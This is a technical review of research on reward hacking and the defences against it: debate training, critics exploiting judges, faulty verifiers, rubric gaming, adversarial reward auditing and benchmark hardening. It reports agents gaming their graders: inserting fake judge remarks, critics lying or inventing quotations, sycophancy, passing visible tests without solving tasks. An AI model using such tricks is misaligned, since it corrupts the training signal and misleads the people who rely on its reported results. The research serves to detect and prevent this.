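The agent learned more slowly in the debate run than in the RLAIF run, which could by itself delay reward hacking. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep debate training stable, and only about half of each batch trained the agent's solutions. Slower learning doesn't easily explain the higher peak, or why accuracy had already leveled off about 40% of the way through training. Still, an RLAIF run at the lower learning rate would be a useful control.

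Debate training also takes more steps to reach its peak, and the two roles may interfere with each other because they share one set of weights. Separate weights would double the memory needed. Debate requires no extra resources once training ends, because developers keep only the agent's first answer and discard the critic, as Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain in a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*.

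### What the agent and the critic learned

In the RLAIF runs, the agent learned to add comments to its solutions, posing as the judge or as an opponent who could find no errors. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In one problem, a secretary always types the letter on top of a pile, and the boss adds letters 1 to 9 to the pile in order during the day. At lunch, the secretary mentions that letter 8 is done. The question is how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. The agent reasoned that each of letters 1 to 7 is either still in the pile or not, which gives $2^7=128$ possibilities. It then added invented remarks from the critic and the judge, such as "Easy win." The judge accepted the answer.

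The agent had overlooked letter 9, which the secretary may already have typed or may type at any point in the afternoon. If $k$ of the first seven letters remain, there are $k+1$ places in the order for letter 9, plus the case in which it is already done. The correct answer is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{7}\binom{7}{k}(k+2)=704$$

In debate, the agent no longer used these tricks, although it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. Some critiques were excellent. For example, when asked for the smallest value of an expression in three positive numbers, the agent answered about 15.86, but the true minimum is about 15.97. The critic pointed out in fewer than 100 words that the agent's value would require a cubic equation with only one real root to have three positive roots, and the judge rejected the solution.

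In other critiques, the critic quibbled over the problem's wording, for instance by asking whether the numbers had to be real. These critiques rarely won a majority of the votes. The critic had instructions to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end, it rarely conceded that a solution was correct, because its reward was higher whenever the judge voted against the agent. Prompting the critic instead to present the strongest evidence against the solution led to the same behavior.

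Kenton and colleagues also looked for the cycling that can occur when two players learn against each other. They matched each version of the agent against slightly earlier and later versions of the critic, and vice versa. The agent improved for roughly the first 40% of training and the critic for roughly the first 25%, after which there was no clear trend or cycle. Because they matched only versions from nearby points in training, they couldn't tell whether a late critic had forgotten how to beat a much earlier agent.

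Reward hacking also seems to carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. When the reward was based on known answers, the agent scored much higher on training problems than on validation problems, and this gap was smaller when the reward came from the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that this is because each kind of problem needs its own mathematics, while a weakness in the judge may be much the same on every problem. If so, the agent could learn a trick that works on every problem from just a few on which the judge is easy to fool.

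Two simpler remedies, both without a critic, did not help. In one, the judge compared two solutions and picked the better one, which led to faster reward hacking. In the other, the agent had to write short numbered steps, and its accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster.

### Weaker judges and misleading instructions

To test a weaker judge, Kenton and colleagues switched off its private reasoning and limited its written response to fewer than 50 words, so it was unlikely to solve the problems itself and had to rely more on the debate. Without a critic, the agent hacked this judge very quickly. A critique slowed the decline in the agent's accuracy, and a rebuttal from the agent slowed it further. With both, the agent was nearly as accurate as the one trained by the standard judge with a critique alone. In preliminary runs with the standard judge, the rebuttal made no difference.

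The extra turn helped even though the arguments were often bad. The critic invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the agent had misread the problem. The agent's rebuttals used capital letters and accusations. Kenton and colleagues nevertheless found that the judge focused more on the mathematics, and regard this as tentative evidence for longer debates.

In another set of runs, the agent was instructed to give a convincing but wrong answer. At first it obeyed, occasionally revealing the instruction with a remark such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Training then taught it to ignore the instruction, and it reached about the same peak accuracy as an agent with normal instructions. This also happened without a critic, so the recovery is not specific to debate. The critic still prevented much of the later decline in accuracy.

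They also instructed the critic to argue for whichever verdict was wrong. With the weakened judge, this critic kept reporting nonexistent errors throughout training, and the judge continued to accept them. The agent's peak accuracy was roughly unaffected, but the judge's verdicts were worse.

Kenton and colleagues call all this a mild test. The agent is told to give wrong answers, but correct answers usually earn the reward, and the agent has no other reason to follow the instruction. A model that had acquired a harmful goal in earlier training might behave correctly during debate and pursue the goal later.

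### Critics that exploit the judge

The stable results depended on a strict word limit. In preliminary runs without one, critiques grew much longer, and the critic won on almost every problem because the judge tended to believe long objections. The agent's accuracy then collapsed, according to Brown-Cohen and Kenton. The simulated car whose adversary always blocked the road failed in a similar way.

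Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all prevented this, although at 150 words the critic used bold type and emphatic language and sometimes dominated. Kenton and colleagues believe that with current models and methods, "hacking the judge is probably the default result" unless developers restrict the players. They also acknowledge that a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton think it is acceptable for the critic to lie, because only the agent's first answer matters after training. They compare the critic to a defense attorney who argues as forcefully as possible whatever the facts, although its role is closer to a prosecutor's. Their argument holds as long as the critic's lies about correct solutions are less persuasive than its true objections to wrong ones. That depends on the judge, and without a word limit this judge could not tell the lies from the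 true objections well enough.

Wells and colleagues (2026), in a concurrent study that Kenton and colleagues discuss, saw this kind of exploitation develop during training. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on MATH, an easier set of competition problems, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as judge. The agent's accuracy on new problems rose throughout training. Training with the critic led to higher final accuracy than training with the judge alone, but lower than training on known answers.

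Meanwhile, after about 50 training steps, the judge began to reject more and more correct solutions in the longer version of the debate, where the agent answered the first critique and the critic then spoke again. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh language. In the longer debates, it often agreed with the solution at first and attacked it only in its final statement, when the agent could no longer reply. A stronger judge, the same Qwen model, showed the same trend, but more slowly.

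The agent improved even though its judge got worse, because the training algorithm compares several solutions to the same problem and depends on correct ones receiving more reward than wrong ones. Suppose 80% of solutions are correct, and the judge at first accepts 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Its verdicts are right 86% of the time. Once the critic has learned to sound harsh, the judge accepts only 40% of the correct solutions and 5% of the wrong ones, and its verdicts are right 51% of the time. A correct solution still receives 0.35 more reward than a wrong one on average, so the agent still learns to be correct. If the critic became so persuasive that both acceptance rates fell to zero, the difference would disappear and learning would stop.

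The accuracy curves come from a single random seed, and Wells and colleagues put more work into the prompts for debate than into those for the comparison without a critic. The result is therefore weak evidence that debate improves accuracy. It is better evidence that critics learn to exploit judges, because the behavior appeared with both judges and is easy to recognize in the transcripts.

Kenton and colleagues attribute some of the difference between the studies to the easier problems that Wells and colleagues used. Qwen could already solve most of them, and Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues limited its private reasoning to 768 tokens, or several hundred words. But the two teams disagree less than their main results suggest, because Kenton and colleagues also saw the critic take over, and prevented it with a word limit.

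Brown-Cohen and Kenton note that speaking last gives the critic an advantage, because it can adapt its objection to the solution, while the agent has to prepare for every possible objection. But this can't be the whole explanation, since the critic also spoke last in most of Kenton and colleagues' debates. Wells and colleagues suggest having both sides make their final statements at the same time, or penalizing the critic when the agent can show that an objection is spurious.

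### Whether the critic has to keep learning

If trained critics learn to exploit the judge, developers might do better with a fixed critic. Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a research group, investigated this in 2026 without training any model. For each question, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, then read one critique of a solution and estimated the probability that the solution was correct.

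The researchers used selection to imitate training. They made the agent stronger by having it pick the best-scoring solution from a larger sample, and the critic stronger by having it pick the most damaging critique from a larger sample. The table illustrates this for two solutions with three critiques each, using invented scores.

| | Judge's scores after each critique | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
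| **Correct solution** | 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| **Wrong solution** | 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

When critiques are not selected for how damaging they are, the wrong solution scores higher on average, so the agent picks it. A critic that always finds the most damaging critique uses the one that exposes the error, and the agent then scores higher with the correct solution. But if one critique of the correct solution were a persuasive lie that cut its score to 0.2, the stronger critic would use that lie and the agent would pick the wrong solution.

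Gould and colleagues used 28 questions that Sonnet could sometimes solve, covering programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs. Without a critic, choosing the solution the judge rated highest raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on the puzzles but lowered it on the programming questions. Adding a critic generally improved accuracy. A stronger critic made almost no further difference on average, although it helped on five of the ten programming questions. Gould and colleagues describe their results on critic optimization as inconclusive.

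On those five questions, the stronger critiques tended to include an input on which the program fails. One program was supposed to compute the average number of steps that a random walk takes to visit every point of a star-shaped network with $N$ arms of length $M$, using the formula $NM(NM+N-1)$. The judge gave the program a score of 0.59 after a weak critique and 0 after a strong one. The strong critique included the example of two arms of length 1, for which the formula gives 6 but the correct number, according to the critique, is 4.

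The correct average is 5 steps, because the first step always reaches the end of one arm and walking from there to the end of the other takes 4 more on average. The critique is therefore right that the formula is wrong, but its own calculation is wrong too. The judge reached the right verdict without a sound proof, which suggests that a false counterexample written just as confidently might also have persuaded the judge.

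Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, found in preliminary experiments that a frozen critic did no better than no critic, and they concluded that the critic has to train together with the agent. The two studies differ in several ways that could explain their different conclusions.

| | Kenton and colleagues | Arcadia Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| **How the agent improves** | Reinforcement learning changes its weights | It picks from a sample of finished solutions |
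| **Critiques behind each solution's score** | 1 | 50 |
| **Private reasoning by the debaters** | Yes | No |
| **Judge's verdict** | Average of eight votes, after reasoning | Probability of a one-word answer |
| **Problems** | Competition mathematics | Programming, puzzles and formal proofs |
| **Fixed critic compared with none** | No better, or worse | Usually better |

The first difference is probably the most important. Selection can only pick from solutions the original model already writes, so an agent can't gradually develop a new trick, such as posing as the judge, and use it on every problem. A fixed critic that handles the original solutions well may fail on the new ones that training produces. Gould and colleagues similarly suggest that a stronger critic may become useful only once the agent has begun to exploit the weaker one.

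A follow-up analysis in the comments on the Arcadia post found that most of the benefit of extra critiques came from averaging over them, which makes the score less noisy. Choosing the most damaging critique added little, except on programming questions with a rebuttal. Arcadia's "fixed critic" is an average over 50 critiques, while the agent in Kenton and colleagues' debates learns from one critique per solution. Developers could perhaps get part of the benefit of debate by averaging several critiques from a fixed critic, though generating them would take more compute.

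Neither result settles the question. Kenton and colleagues give no detailed results for their frozen critics, and Arcadia's sample is too small to detect a modest gain. Mian Wu and colleagues did favor a trained critic in RLAC, but an external check confirmed each of its objections, so it couldn't win just by sounding harsh. A more decisive experiment would use reinforcement learning to train one agent against a frozen critic and another against a critic that learns, with the same learning rate and number of critiques for both agents.

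### When a critique helps a weak judge

Training can only help if the critique is useful to the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) measured whether it was for several pairs of models, again without training. The critic was free to agree with the solution. The post *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) extended the tests to mathematics.

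They scored the judge by macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for correct and wrong solutions. Each F1 score is the harmonic mean of the share of the judge's verdicts of that kind that are right and the share of solutions of that kind that it identifies. If 70% of solutions are correct and the judge accepts everything, F1 is 0.82 for the correct solutions and 0 for the wrong ones, so macro-F1 is 0.41.

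| Task | Debater and judge | Solution alone | With one critique | With critique and rebuttals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Puzzles** | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| **Puzzles** | Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| **Programming** | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| **Programming** | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
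| **Programming** | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| **Mathematics** | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| **Mathematics** | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| **Mathematics** | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

A single critique brought large gains on the puzzles and, for the stronger Qwen pair, on programming. Rebuttals added little. Elasky and colleagues report that debate helps in five of the eight cases, but they mainly compare it with a judge that reads the solution and then further arguments from the same model, which often make the judge too willing to agree. Compared with a judge that reads only the solution, which is closer to Kenton and colleagues' baseline, debate clearly helps in four cases and shows no gain in the fifth, gpt-oss on mathematics.

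From the puzzles and programming tasks, Elasky and colleagues hypothesize that a critique helps under two conditions: the critic must be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims. They call this a hypothesis because the analysis included only five pairs of models. Among the correct verdicts they reviewed, the gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 82% when it was given only one side, but in 31% when a critic was present.

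Even the judges that benefited may have relied heavily on the critic's opinion. On one measure, the stronger Qwen judge was correct in 87.5% of the cases where the critic was right and 46.6% of those where it was wrong. This gap is partly because critics make more mistakes on harder problems, but Elasky and colleagues conclude that much of the benefit probably comes from judges "rubber stamping" a better-informed critic. One commenter objected that a critic with no duty to oppose is part of a more elaborate grader rather than an adversary.

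During training, a judge can learn from whether an honest critic agrees or disagrees. Kenton and colleagues' critic learned to object to almost everything, so the mere fact that it objected gave the judge almost no information, and the judge had to assess the content of the objection.

Kenton and colleagues tested whether rewarding a critic based on known answers could teach it to be both accurate and persuasive. A critic rewarded for classifying solutions correctly learned to do so reasonably well, but one rewarded only for convincing the judge of the correct verdict improved slowly. The critic's knowledge was apparently not the main limit, and they suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy or too hard to change.

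### From mathematics to contested questions

Most of these findings required problems with known answers. Without those answers, the rising reward in Kenton and colleagues' RLAIF runs would have looked like success. But developers who have the answers can train on them directly, which gave 77.3% accuracy, so mathematics is more useful for testing debate than as an application of it. Brown-Cohen and Kenton hope to use debate to judge qualities that no program can check, such as whether code is easy to maintain or whether open-ended research is good.

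Mathematics is an easier setting in one respect, because the judge could solve about two thirds of the problems itself and could often check an objection by redoing a calculation. No calculation can settle whether a city should spend its money on a park or a bus line. If a critic truthfully objects that the park serves fewer people, and the agent truthfully replies that the bus line will take years to build, the verdict depends on how the judge weighs the two points. Kenton and colleagues expect it to be much harder in such cases to distinguish sound reasoning from flattery or a merely plausible argument.

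In another respect, their task was harder than it needed to be, because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, not whether the reasoning was sound. Even if a critic exposes a faulty step, the answer may be correct by luck, so the judge may have to solve the whole problem to find out. A judge of written arguments could instead mark down the faulty step. Because the judge assessed only the final answer, their accuracy figures also include correct answers that the agent reached by bad reasoning.

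Measuring success is the larger obstacle. A value-laden question may have no single correct verdict, and without one the MCC cannot be calculated. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest training with smaller language models and using a more capable one as a stand-in for ground truth. This would show whether the small judge's verdicts drift away from the large one's, but it would miss any weakness the two share, such as a bias toward long or emphatic objections.

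Kenton and colleagues' word limit illustrates the problem. A developer can tell from the rewards alone that a critic is winning nearly every debate, but needs known answers to check whether the agent should be losing. A limit of 100 words that works for competition mathematics could be far too short for a dispute about research or policy, and without known answers, the developer could not measure accuracy to find out.

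## Adversaries that look for undeserved reward

When correct answers aren't known, developers depend on the checker to judge the agent's outputs. The agent learns more slowly if the checker rejects correct outputs, but if it accepts wrong ones, training rewards them and the agent may learn to produce more of them. An adversary can search for these wrongly accepted outputs before the agent finds them, or learn to recognize them so that they receive less reward.

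### How accepted errors spread

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when training favors accepted errors. They assume that the checker stays the same throughout and never rejects a correct answer. Let $p$ be the share of answers that the checker accepts and $q$ the share of those that are wrong. The average reward is $p$, and the share of correct answers is $p(1-q)$. Correctness falls while the reward rises whenever

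$$p\,\dot q>(1-q)\,\dot p$$

where a dot means the rate of change during training. The left side is the loss from errors taking up more of the accepted answers, and the right side is the gain from more answers being accepted.

Suppose the checker accepts 60% of answers and 30% of those are wrong, so 42% of all answers are both accepted and correct. Training then raises acceptance to 70%. If 30% of accepted answers are still wrong, the share that is accepted and correct rises to 49%. If 45% of accepted answers are now wrong, that share falls to 38.5%, although the average reward has risen from 0.6 to 0.7.

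Moya and colleagues show that $q$ grows exactly when

$$u\cdot v+q\,\|u\|^2>0$$

For each group of answers, one direction of change in the network's weights raises the group's log-probability fastest. The vector $u$ is this direction for accepted errors minus the one for correct answers, and $v$ is the direction for correct answers minus the one for rejected answers. The first term is positive if the change that favors correct answers over rejected ones also favors accepted errors over correct ones. The second term is never negative and increases with $q$, so it helps errors spread more when they are already common.

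The simplest case has one answer of each kind, and the model has a separate adjustable score for each. The first term is then −1 and the second is $2q$, so the error's share of accepted answers grows only if it is already more than half. Real networks use the same weights for many answers, which can lower that threshold. In a small simulation with shared weights, correctness rose throughout training when 10% of accepted answers were wrong at the start, rose and then fell when 30% were wrong, and fell throughout when 50% were wrong.

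Sharing weights also affects which errors spread. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, point out that at the optimum of the KL-penalized objective, the relative probabilities of accepted answers to a prompt don't change. The optimal policy multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that depends only on its reward, and a correct answer and an accepted error have the same reward. Actual training departs from this optimum because an update for one prompt also changes the answers to others.

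They measured the effect in a transformer with about 100,000 parameters that learned 64 multiplication problems. For each problem, the checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong one. If the checker accepts 13 on many problems, training on each of them makes 13 more likely on every problem, while training on each problem where the checker rejects 13 makes it less likely. Before training, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. After training, the share was 2.5% when each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem, and 16% when the same wrong answer was accepted on all 64. The rise to 16% is within the margin of error, but at a higher learning rate the share grew by about 60 percentage points. When each problem had its own weights, the number of problems sharing a wrong answer made almost no difference.

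The checker's error rate was the same in all these runs, so that rate alone is a poor predictor of the damage. Two repairs that removed the same number of errors led to true accuracies that differed by up to 38 percentage points. Li and colleagues recommend first repairing the errors that the model already makes on many prompts. Their model is tiny, and they offer this only as a hypothesis for why studies of larger models disagree about whether training amplifies reward hacking.

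### Why training logs are not enough

Moya and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee detecting wrong answers the checker accepted from the training records alone, even if those records include every output, verdict and network weight. Suppose that in one case all accepted answers are correct, and in another some are wrong. If the checker gives the same verdicts in both, training proceeds identically and leaves the same records, so any alarm based on those records must go off equally often in both cases. This is a worst-case result, because it treats any accepted answer as possibly wrong. Someone who knows the subject can still spot a mistake by reading the answer, using knowledge that doesn't come from the checker.

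Their remedy is to audit some of the accepted answers, which means establishing whether they are really correct. Let $g$ be the weight change that raises the reward fastest and $h$ the one that makes the audited errors more likely fastest. The correction adds the following to each update:

$$-\lambda\left(h-\frac{g\cdot h}{\|g\|^2}\,g\right)$$

The subtraction removes the part of $h$ that points along $g$, so the correction doesn't slow the growth of the reward. So if the audits cover all the errors, any probability the correction takes from accepted errors goes to correct answers. The strength $\lambda$ has to be large enough to outweigh the pressure towards errors.

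Moya and colleagues tested this on Qwen2-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters. The model had to replace every digit in a sequence according to given rules, but the checker looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint in which those two digits were right and the earlier ones wrong. After ordinary training, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when the audits covered every accepted answer, and 95.2% when they covered a quarter. The hint made this error unusually easy to learn, so the low accuracy after ordinary training is weak evidence of how often such failures occur elsewhere. The result for partial audits is more useful, although the audits in this experiment made no mistakes.

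### Seven faulty checkers and an exact one

Some faults in checkers are harmless. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model against seven deliberately degraded checkers. An exact checker also scored every output but did not influence the training.

The model had to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request. A request has ten features, such as the tool involved and the user's role. Because there are only 124,416 possible requests, a computer can work out exactly which features decided each case. The true score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of cited features that mattered) and recall (the share of deciding features that the model cited), less penalties for excessive length or a wrong decision. The model scored 0.731 before this training.

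| Checker | Its fault | Reward it reported | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Exact** | None | 0.932, 0.887 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| **Sufficiency** | Ignores superfluous features | 1.000, 0.988 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| **Recall only** | Measures recall without precision | 1.000 | 0.692 |
| **Outcome only** | Checks the decision but not the reasons | 1.000 | 0.714 |
| **Noisy** | Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.515, 0.346 | 0.678, 0.648 |
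| **Coarse** | Can't tell some similar features apart | 0.961, 0.975 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| **Outdated** | Lacks one of the program's rules | 0.619, 0.458 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| **Language model** | Uses a model to identify the cited features | 1.000 | 0.865 |

Where two numbers appear, they come from two training runs. The reported rewards come from a few cases checked during training, and the true scores come from 96 new cases, so the two columns differ even for the exact checker.

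The reported reward was a poor guide to the true score. It was a perfect 1.000 with both the sufficiency checker and the language model, but the sufficiency checker made the agent worse, while the language model did no measurable harm. The outdated checker gave low rewards to an agent that had improved.

The sufficiency checker tests whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision. Adding features to a sufficient set leaves it sufficient, so the agent learned to cite nearly everything. The checker gives the maximum score to an explanation that cites eight features when only three matter, even though its precision is 0.375 and its recall is 1, for a true score of about 0.55.

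The outcome-only checker failed for a different reason. The model's decisions were almost always right, so nearly every explanation got the same reward. Since the training algorithm learns from differences in reward between outputs for the same case, the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps.

Arunkumar and colleagues also looked for a way to predict the damage before training. They measured how often each checker scores the worse of two explanations higher, counting a tie as half an error. This selection error was 0.504 for the outcome-only checker, which is about chance, 0.208 for sufficiency and 0.030 for the coarse checker. In their original runs, damage was roughly proportional to the selection error multiplied by the share of training steps that taught the model something. For the same product, checkers that overrate explanations did 2.3 times as much damage as those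 that underrate them, because overrating gives the agent a bad behavior to aim for, whereas underrating mostly wastes good examples. A checker that can't be exact should therefore be too strict rather than too lenient.

The direction of these effects replicated more consistently than their size. In ten further runs with different software and settings, the agent trained with the sufficiency checker always ended with a lower true score than the one trained with the exact checker, and in seven runs the gap exceeded two standard errors. But the gap was between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original runs, and Arunkumar and colleagues couldn't explain why it was so much smaller. Developers can therefore use the test to identify which faults to worry about, but not to predict how much a given fault will lower the true score.

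### Exploiting a rubric

For open-ended questions, developers often write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for each prompt. A language model, the checker, decides which criteria the answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions. They used GPT-4o-mini as the weak checker, GPT-OSS-120B as the strong one, and three stronger models from different companies as a reference panel.

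At regular intervals, they took the criteria the checker had just started crediting and counted how many of them all three panel members rejected.

| | Weak checker | Strong checker |
|---|---|---|
| **Agreement with the panel before training, medicine** | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| **Agreement with the panel before training, science** | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| **New credit rejected by the panel, medicine** | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21% |
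| **New credit rejected by the panel, science** | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28% |

Before training, the weak checker wrongly gave credit for only about 10% of the medical criteria, so measuring its errors only at that point would have greatly understated the problem. By the end of training, most of the credit the agent was learning to get was undeserved. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the agent trained with the weak checker peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The agent trained with the strong checker was still improving when training ended.

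The two checkers made the same kinds of mistake, although the weak one made about seven times as many. In 36% of the mistakes, the checker accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion. In 35%, it assumed something that wasn't in the answer, and in 29% it accepted a related point in place of the required one. These proportions hardly changed during training, so the agent was learning to exploit weaknesses that were there from the start.

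Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They had the agent write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without seeing the rubric. This difference usually stopped shrinking within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's scores. Moya and colleagues' theorem implies that no such signal can be guaranteed to work, but one may still work in practice.

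A better checker can't fix a bad rubric. After medical training with the strong checker, panel members who used the rubric preferred the trained agent's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

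The probable cause is that 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, while less than 9% penalized errors or unwanted content. Suppose nine of ten equally weighted criteria each ask for a topic, and the tenth asks for accuracy. An accurate answer that covers five topics scores 0.6. Adding three more topics and a false claim raises its score to 0.8. Rubric writers can easily list what an answer should mention, but they can't list every way it might mislead.

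Mahmoud and colleagues ran each training configuration only once, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary by chance between runs. The panel consists of language models that may share the checkers' blind spots. They also didn't test whether a rubric with more penalties would have prevented the decline.

### Adversarial Reward Auditing

Developers can train an adversary to exploit the reward before the agent does. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a method of this kind for RLHF, called Adversarial Reward Auditing (ARA). One language model, the hacker, learns to get high scores from a fixed reward model. A much smaller network, the auditor, learns to recognize which of those scores are undeserved.

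The auditor doesn't read the text. Its input is the activation of the reward model's last layer before the score, a list of about 4,000 numbers. Its output $A$ is the estimated probability that the answer is genuinely good. The hacker's reward is

$$R+\lambda_A\log A$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score and $\lambda_A$ is 0.5. If the auditor gives an answer a probability of 0.21, the hacker loses 0.78, whereas at 0.89 it loses only 0.06. The hacker therefore has to find answers that score well and also look genuine to the auditor. A KL penalty keeps its writing close to normal language.

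The auditor needs examples of both kinds. The good ones are answers that people preferred in the original comparison data, which Beigi and colleagues also check against ground truth for each task. The hacker supplies the bad ones, but some of its high-scoring answers may really be good. ARA therefore gives each a suspicion score:

$$S=(1-C)\,G$$

Here $G$ is the amount by which the reward for the hacker's answer exceeds the reward for the preferred answer, divided by the gap between the rewards for the preferred and rejected answers. $C$ measures how similar two directions in the reward model's activations are, from the rejected answer to the preferred one and from the rejected answer to the hacker's, and is 1 if they are the same. Suppose the rejected answer scores 1, the preferred one 2 and the hacker's 4, so $G=2$. If $C=0.9$, the hacker's answer seems to be better in the same way as the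 preferred one, and $S$ is only 0.2. If $C=0.2$, it gets its high score in some other way, and $S$ is 1.6.

Training two networks against each other can go in circles, as simple games show, so Beigi and colleagues use three stabilizing measures:

- The auditor learns more slowly than the hacker. For the first 200 steps, it updates once for every five hacker updates. After that, it updates only while the hacker's recent answers are fooling it on average.
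- A store of up to 1,000 earlier answers that still fool the auditor stops it from forgetting old tricks.
- The hacker trains against a running average of the auditor, which moves only 0.5% of the way towards the current version at each update.

The first two clearly matter. The final agent exploited the tests in 18.4% of programming tasks, but this rose to 25.5% without the initial period and to 25.0% with a store of only 250 answers.

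In the second stage, the auditor stays fixed and a new agent trains on the gated reward

$$R_{\text{gated}}=R\cdot A^{\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ sets how harshly the gate treats suspect answers. On a test set of high-scoring answers, the reward model gave genuine ones an average of 0.91 and exploitative ones 0.89, so its scores couldn't separate them. The auditor's averages were 0.89 and 0.21. With $\gamma=2$, a typical genuine answer earns 0.91 × 0.89² = 0.72, and a typical exploitative one earns 0.89 × 0.21² = 0.04. The formula works only for positive rewards, because a small $A$ would bring a negative reward closer to zero and so benefit a suspect answer.

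The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and code gaming means passing the visible tests without solving the problem. For the fourth column, Beigi and colleagues retrained the reward model on the hacker's answers, without an auditor.

| | Before RLHF | Ordinary RLHF | With KL penalty | Retrained reward model | ARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
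| **Sycophancy** | 34.1% | 67.6% | 53.8% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| **Helpfulness score** | 44.8 | 79.2 | 70.1 | 70.4 | 78.6 |
| **Code gaming** | 3.8% | 56.9% | 43.7% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
| **Problems solved on hidden tests** | 31.6% | 37.1% | 34.8% | 36.8% | 38.4% |
| **Answer length in tokens** | 142 | 341 | 261 | 184 | 157 |

ARA removed about 93% of the sycophancy that ordinary training had added, with almost no loss of helpfulness. It removed about 73% of the added code gaming, but the rate was still nearly five times what it had been before RLHF. Results were similar for two other models with 7 billion parameters.

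Beigi and colleagues argue that ARA outperforms the retrained reward model because retraining is a one-time fix, whereas the auditor acts throughout training. But the auditor is also fixed while the agent trains, so this can't be the full explanation. The auditor may do better because it reads the reward model's internal activations, or because it was trained against a hacker optimized to evade it.

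The auditor may also be less accurate than the averages suggest. The genuine examples in both training and testing were answers that people preferred, while the hacker wrote the bad examples for training. The auditor could therefore have learned partly to recognize who wrote an answer, although the improvement in the final agents suggests that it learned more than that. The paper reports that the auditor misclassified only about 5% of each kind of answer in the programming task, which implies an AUC of at least 0.89. (AUC is the probability that the auditor ranks a random genuine answer above a random exploitative one.) Elsewhere the paper gives the AUC as 0.84, so the two figures must come from different test data.

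An auditor trained on one kind of exploitation only partly recognizes others. Auditors for sycophancy and long-windedness worked fairly well on each other's cases, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.77. For transfers that involved code gaming, the AUC was only 0.55 to 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. Developers would therefore need to know roughly which kinds of exploitation to expect. They would also need ground truth for checking the good examples and access to the reward model's internals. Nobody has shown that the method works for models much larger than these.

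### Repairing the checker automatically

When the checker is a program, an adversary's findings can lead to a permanent repair. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) begins by measuring how many checkers need one. Three leading models attempted 1,968 command-line tasks from five sets, with instructions to pass the checker without doing the work. The models couldn't see the checker's code. They succeeded on 323 tasks, or 16%. A language model judged whether each success was an exploit, and a manual review of 49 of the exploitable tasks found no false alarms. A later paper by an overlapping team reports 409 exploitable tasks out of 1,860, apparently based on the same 3,632 successful attacks, so the share depends on how tasks that appear in more than one set are counted.

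Their repair method uses three language models in turn. The hacker tries to pass the checker without solving the task, the fixer changes the checker to block the attack, and the solver attempts the task honestly. If the solver fails, the method undoes the change, because otherwise the fixer could block every attack by making the checker reject everything. The cycle repeats until the hacker fails three times in a row or ten rounds have passed. The hacker may read the checker's code, which helps a weak model find faults that a stronger one might discover without seeing the code. Tasks with similar checkers also share repairs.

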